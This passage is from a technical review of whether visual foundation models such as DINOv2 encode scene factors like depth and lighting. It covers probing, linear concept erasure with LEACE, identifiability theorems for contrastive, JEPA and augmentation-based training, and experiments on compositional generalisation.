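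Researchers can ask a simpler question by erasing a factor instead of editing it: what does the network lose when the factor is no longer readable? Chen and colleagues cite one erasure method, amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe succeeds. The researcher then measures how much worse the model performs, compared with removing the same number of random directions.

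The repetition is necessary because removing one direction rarely removes all the information. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), removing everything along w makes the probe output zero for every patch. But if the features tend to change along c = (2, 1) as depth increases, then after the removal they still change with depth along (2, 1) − 10/25 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6), and a new probe can use that change.

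LEACE, a later method, removes all linear information about a factor in one step while changing the features as little as possible on average. If w holds the weights of a least-squares probe, c is the covariance of the features with depth, and μ is the average of the features, the formula for a single factor is

h′ = h − [w · (h − μ) / (w · c)] c

LEACE takes the probe's reading but subtracts it along c, the direction in which the features vary with depth. For a patch with h − μ = (1, 1), the reading is 7 and w · c is 10, so LEACE subtracts 0.7 × (2, 1) and leaves (−0.4, 0.3). Across the dataset, the covariance between features and depth becomes zero, so no linear probe trained with squared error can do better than always guessing the average depth.

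One could erase depth from every patch at a middle layer of an encoder, then test the final features on tasks such as outlining objects or matching points. If performance fell much more than after removing random directions, later layers must use something that the erasure removed, though it might not be depth. In photographs of rooms, depth is correlated with height in the picture, so erasing depth also removes much of the information about height. It would be useful to compare this with erasing height alone, and to test on pictures in which height does not predict depth.

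If performance didn't drop, that would also be hard to interpret. Depth might remain in a nonlinear form that no weighted sum can recover, or later layers might recompute it from outlines and textures that the erasure left intact. Erasure is also all or nothing, so it can't show whether the output changes gradually with depth or in physically correct ways.

Testing an encoder requires an edit with a predictable effect elsewhere in the picture. Suppose an experimenter edits a middle layer to double the encoded distance of a car on a flat road, but leaves the road's features unchanged. If the network has one description of the scene, a probe on the last layer should find that the road beneath the tyres is also farther away. If only the car's distance changes, the edit has altered a label attached to the car rather than a description of the whole scene.

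## What training objectives can be expected to recover

An edit can change a car's encoded distance without changing other properties only if the network represents distance as something like a separate variable. Whether training should produce such a variable depends on whether the data and the objective determine the underlying factors, and up to what ambiguity. This is the question of identifiability, and the best-known general result on it is negative.

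### Why pictures alone are not enough

Let D be an object's distance and L the strength of the light, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Suppose the two vary independently and each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Now define two new variables:

A = (D + L)/√2, B = (D − L)/√2

A and B are also independent of each other, and each follows the same bell curve. A program that picks A and B at random, converts them back into D and L, and draws the scene would produce each picture as often as one that picks D and L directly. Unlabelled pictures therefore can't show which pair of variables is the right one, even though A and B each mix distance with light.

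Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of independent continuous factors has infinitely many such alternatives, whether or not the factors follow bell curves. In these alternatives, every new variable depends on every original factor. One way to build them is to stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, mix the factors as above, and undo the stretching. A method can therefore separate the factors only with assumptions about both the model and the data.

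"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports on more than 12,000 networks trained on seven datasets of simple images, using six methods meant to separate the factors that vary between images. The random seed and hyperparameters had more effect than the choice of method on how well the networks separated these factors, and the study found no reliable way to identify the successful networks without labels.

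The theorem doesn't rule out success on real photographs, which may have structure that a method could exploit with the right assumptions. It also covers only collections of separate pictures. Most visual foundation models learn from related pictures, such as two crops of one photograph or two frames of a video, or from pictures with captions or labels. Most positive results depend on this extra information.

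### Recovery up to a rotation

Contrastive training gives paired pictures similar features and unpaired pictures different ones. For a pair x and x̃ and a set of other pictures x_i, the loss is

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / (e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σ_i e^(f(x)·f(x_i)/τ)) ]

where f(x) is the picture's list of features, scaled to length 1, and τ is a constant. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that a network with the lowest possible loss recovers the scene's factors up to a rotation or reflection, under these assumptions:

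- The factors form a point z on a sphere, and all points are equally likely.
- The paired picture's factors z̃ scatter evenly around z, with probability proportional to e^(κ z·z̃).
- Different factors always produce different pictures.
- The network is flexible enough, and the number of comparison pictures is unlimited.

The loss is lowest when the similarity of two pictures' features matches how likely the two scenes are to form a pair. That likelihood depends only on z·z̃, so the features must preserve this product, and therefore the distance, between any two scenes. Rotations and reflections are the only maps of a sphere that preserve all distances.

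Even scatter is the demanding assumption, because it requires the two pictures in a pair to differ slightly in every factor. Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theory on 250,000 rendered pictures of a teapot with ten factors, including its position, its colour and the position of a spotlight. They made suitable pairs by choosing scenes with similar factor values, which requires knowing the factors. In the table, R² measures how well a linear readout predicts all ten factors. The one-to-one score measures how well each factor correlates with a single feature, using the best matching of features to factors.

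| Pairs | Space for the features | R² (%) | One-to-one score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby factor values | Box | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Nearby factor values | Unrestricted | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Nearby factor values | Sphere | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary augmentations | Sphere | 45.5 | 46.3 |

In the second row, a linear readout recovers the factors almost perfectly, even though the individual features mix them. In the last row, which is closest to everyday contrastive training, the readout explains less than half of the variance. The theorem is therefore better evidence of what well-chosen pairs could achieve than of what existing models have learned.

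Video may supply better pairs because most factors barely change between nearby frames while a few change a lot, which breaks the symmetry that allows rotations. On outlines of pedestrians from KITTI videos, an objective that uses this pattern raised the one-to-one score from 58.3% to 77.1%.

More recent theory covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), the family that includes V-JEPA. A JEPA predicts the features of one view or frame from those of another. The basic objective does not determine these features even up to a rotation. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that once the prediction error is zero, any invertible linear transformation of the features also gives zero error.

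LeJEPA, a recent variant, also pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that this recovers the factors up to a rotation if the factors themselves are Gaussian. In the class of worlds they studied, no other distribution gives the same guarantee. Distances can't be negative and light directions lie on a sphere, so neither is exactly Gaussian, but the guarantee weakens gradually as conditions depart from the ideal. The proof covers only networks with exactly as many features as the world has factors, as *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out, whereas real encoders have far more features.

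### Why a probe can succeed where an edit fails

The difference between a rotation and a general linear mix matters for interventions. Suppose a network stores

h₁ = D + L, h₂ = L

A linear probe recovers distance perfectly as h₁ − h₂, where h₂ is the light, so its weights are w = (1, −1). The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds (0.5, −0.5) to the features, which also lowers the light by 0.5. The edit therefore fails the test of leaving unrelated factors unchanged, even though the probe is perfect. The correct edit adds (1, 0), which cannot be determined from the probe's weights alone.

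The problem disappears with a rotation. If the network stores A and B from the earlier example, the probe's weights are (1/√2, 1/√2), and adding those weights to the features raises D by 1 and leaves L unchanged. Changing A alone would still alter both D and L, so a researcher needs labels, or some other clue, to find the right direction.

One way to handle a general linear mix is to edit along the covariance of the features with distance, the direction that LEACE uses for erasure. If D and L are independent, this direction is (1, 0), which is correct. If their correlation is 0.5, as it might be in a collection where distant scenes are mostly outdoors and bright, the direction becomes (1.5, 0.5). Raising the distance reading by 1 along this direction also raises the light by 0.5.

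*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) undoes the rotation without labels. If a chair's distance affects only the pixels around the chair while the light affects the whole picture, A and B each affect the whole picture because each mixes distance with light. The method therefore searches for the rotation in which the variables affect the fewest pixels in total. It can run on an already trained network, and on encoders trained on rendered scenes it matched a rotation fitted with labels.

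The method requires that no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels across the dataset. This seems a strong condition for photographs. A chair can stand anywhere, so across the dataset its distance can affect any pixel, just as the light can. Measuring something other than raw pixels might help, but Zheng and colleagues tested the method only on simulated and rendered scenes.

### What augmentations should remove

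Ordinary augmentations don't change every factor slightly. They change some a lot and leave others alone. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the factors that never change content, c, and those that may change style, s. Their main theorem concerns a network g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

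The first term penalises any difference between the features of a picture and its altered copy, so features that depend on style raise the loss. The second, the entropy H, favours features that are spread out as widely as possible, so discarding content also raises the loss. With the right number of features, the best solution contains all the content and no style.

This theorem allows factors to depend on one another, unlike the theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues. But it recovers the content only as a block, up to an arbitrary invertible function. The content factors could remain mixed, and the function could be so nonlinear that a linear probe fails. *SplitJEPA* (2026) adds prediction, which first reduces this ambiguity to a rotation.

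The theorem leads to testable predictions. Colour jitter changes the apparent colour of the light, so it should make a network less likely to encode that colour. A mirror flip moves a lamp from the left of the picture to the right and turns a left ear into a right one, so flips should make a network less likely to distinguish left from right.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested several augmentations on rendered images of seven kinds of object under a coloured spotlight. The table gives accuracy for object class and R² for the other factors.

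| Augmentations | Object class | Light position | Light colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The light's colour becomes unreadable with colour distortion, but it was barely readable even without it. The background's colour is a much better test, and its score falls from 1.00 to 0.01 when colour distortion is added, as predicted.

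The score of 0.93 for the light's position, in the last row, is more surprising. The crops were randomly flipped, which should have made it hard to tell which side the light was on. The network may have learned to recognise flipped pictures, for instance from details that never occur in the original renderings, and to correct for the flip. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the scene could have produced every altered picture. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that real augmentations break this assumption.

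What a probe can recover also depends on which layer it reads. Contrastive networks usually end in a few extra layers that researchers discard after training. When paired pictures differed in the positions of the object and the light, predicting the light's position gave an R² of 0.00 from the final output but 0.59 from an earlier layer. Colour distortion removed information about the background's colour from both.

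DINOv2 encodes depth well even though it is trained on crops. Enlarging a crop to twice its size makes a chair look as if it were at half the distance, so this training should discourage features that record distance in metres. The patch features, which depth probes read, may still keep this information because DINOv2 compares different crops through its whole-image summary and extra final layers. Cropping also preserves relative depth, since it doesn't change which of two chairs is nearer.

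The evidence on left and right gives the theory little support. The clearest left-right confusion came from Stable Diffusion, whose objective doesn't require a picture and its mirror image to have the same features. DINOv2, which does train with flips, has concepts that mark the left and right of the frame. These concepts are in patch features, so again they don't contradict the theorem. A fair test would compare how well a probe distinguishes left from right in DINOv2's patch features, its image summary and the discarded layers.

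Probing results for colour fit the prediction a little better. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that, on simple test pictures, CLIP was best at colours and DINOv2 was best at shapes. CLIP's training alters image colours much less than DINOv2's does, but its captions also name colours, which could explain the result equally well. How well large models capture the colour of the light itself remains largely unmeasured.

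### Labels and hidden patches

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul et al., 2024) proves a recovery theorem for training on category labels too. It assumes that each category has a typical set of factor values and that the category's examples scatter evenly around it. If the categories are numerous and varied enough, a network with the lowest possible classification loss recovers the factors up to a linear map.

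People tend to photograph cups from closer than cars, so category labels hold some information about distance. Consistent with this, DeiT III, which learned from labels, came second to DINOv2 on indoor depth. But if people photograph cups and cars under the same range of light directions, the categories don't differ in light direction. The variety condition then isn't met for that factor, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the network to recover it.

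Networks can retain more than the theorem guarantees. Reizinger and colleagues trained a convolutional network only to name the shape in pictures from the 3D Shapes dataset. A linear readout from the network then predicted the horizontal viewing angle with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a readout from the pixels. The dataset combines every shape with every angle, so the labels carry no information about the angle. The network may just have passed this information along from the pictures, so an untrained network would have been a useful baseline. The researchers included that baseline for real photographs, and linear classifiers could recognise unusually dark or bright pictures even from untrained networks.

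*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (2023) proves that a masked autoencoder's encoder can recover the information that the hidden and visible parts of a picture share. This should include the direction of sunlight, which affects patches all over the picture, but not the grain of one floorboard.

*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) uses a simplified linear model to explain how masked prediction differs from plain reconstruction. Suppose one pixel flickers at random with a variance of 10, while two others rise and fall together with the light, each with a variance of 1. If a network can keep only one number and must reconstruct all three pixels, it does best to keep the flicker. If it must instead predict hidden pixels from visible ones, it does best to keep the light level, because the flicker doesn't help predict the other pixels.

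MAE's poor depth scores don't contradict these results, because the recovery is only up to a one-to-one map, which may be too complex for a small probe to invert. *Masked prediction tasks* (2022) found, for simple models of sequences, that what training recovers can also depend heavily on exactly which parts of the sequence the task hides and predicts.

### Combinations missing from the training data

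If a model's features are a linear mix of the factors, a probe trained on enough values of each factor should also work on combinations it wasn't trained on. Researchers can test this without knowing how the model was trained. Suppose, for example, that an object's features are the sum of a color vector and a shape vector. The features of a blue circle then equal those of a blue square plus those of a red circle minus those of a red square. Uselis and colleagues proved that for such features, if the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to classify all the others.

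In the first experiments, networks were trained from scratch on pictures that varied in two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, with some combinations left out. When each property had three values and each value appeared in two training combinations, accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations but much lower on new ones. For recognising digits in new colours, it fell by about 78%. In a harder setting, where each value appeared in only one training combination, accuracy still dropped by 60–80% on new combinations even with four times as many pictures of the same training combinations.

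Training on more combinations did help. When training covered over three quarters of them, the features became close to sums of separate parts, and accuracy on new combinations exceeded 90% on most datasets. When it covered around a quarter, the networks' accuracy on new combinations was only 60–80%, even though a probe trained on all combinations could read both properties perfectly. A probe can therefore score highly even when the readout depends on having seen the combination.

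Uselis and colleagues then tested frozen features from DINO, DINOv2, CLIP and an ImageNet classifier. All did better on new combinations than networks trained from scratch, but none was nearly perfect in all cases, and all improved when the probe was trained on more combinations. In every dataset, the best model exceeded 90% on at least one property. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that success on all new combinations requires features that add up in this way, with different properties at right angles to each other, and finds that current encoders only partly have this structure.

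These results are evidence against exact linear recovery in large models, but most of the test images were coloured digits, sprites and simple rendered objects, which look little like photographs. The properties tested were mostly colours, shapes and backgrounds. An equivalent test for scene factors would train a depth probe on daylit rooms and lamplit streets, then test it on lamplit rooms. If the error rose sharply, the depth readout would depend on the lighting.

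### Whether scale makes causal methods unnecessary

One view is that ordinary training at scale will produce causal variables without anyone designing for them. The best argument for this view is the recovery theorems, which cover contrastive, predictive and supervised training and don't require a causal graph. Linear mixing would also be easy to undo. If a network's features were an exact linear mix of ten factors, a dozen varied scenes with known factor values would be enough to recover the mix, and a researcher could then read or edit each factor separately. If this view is right, explicit causal representation learning would add little to pretraining.

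The argument depends on the recovery being nearly exact, and the experiments with new combinations suggest that it isn't. Uselis and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. They found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur in the captions of 400 million LAION images. Many of the missing pairs, such as "liquid bed", are nonsense, but others, such as "tiny seat", make sense.

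Schölkopf and colleagues want causal representation learning to recover the relations between factors as well as the separate factors. For example, closing the curtains darkens a room, but darkening the room by dimming the lights doesn't close the curtains. A network could represent both the curtains and the brightness perfectly and still not represent which affects the other, since none of the theorems above recovers the direction of cause and effect. Learning that direction usually takes interventions or strong assumptions, and collections of still photographs seldom show what happened when someone changed one thing.

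*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a complete causal graph as impractical for a foundation model. It suggests learning causal structure implicitly at scale and adding explicit constraints only where a task needs guarantees. For scene factors, that could mean keeping DINOv2's existing training and adding pairs of pictures that differ only in the position of a lamp.

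The two sides may disagree less about data than they seem to. Uselis and colleagues enlarged their datasets without adding new combinations, whereas a larger collection of web photographs usually contains more of them. Scale could therefore help by increasing variety, although rare combinations would be added slowly. To measure how much of the benefit comes from variety alone, researchers could train the same model on two collections of equal size, one with many more combinations of distance, lighting and material.
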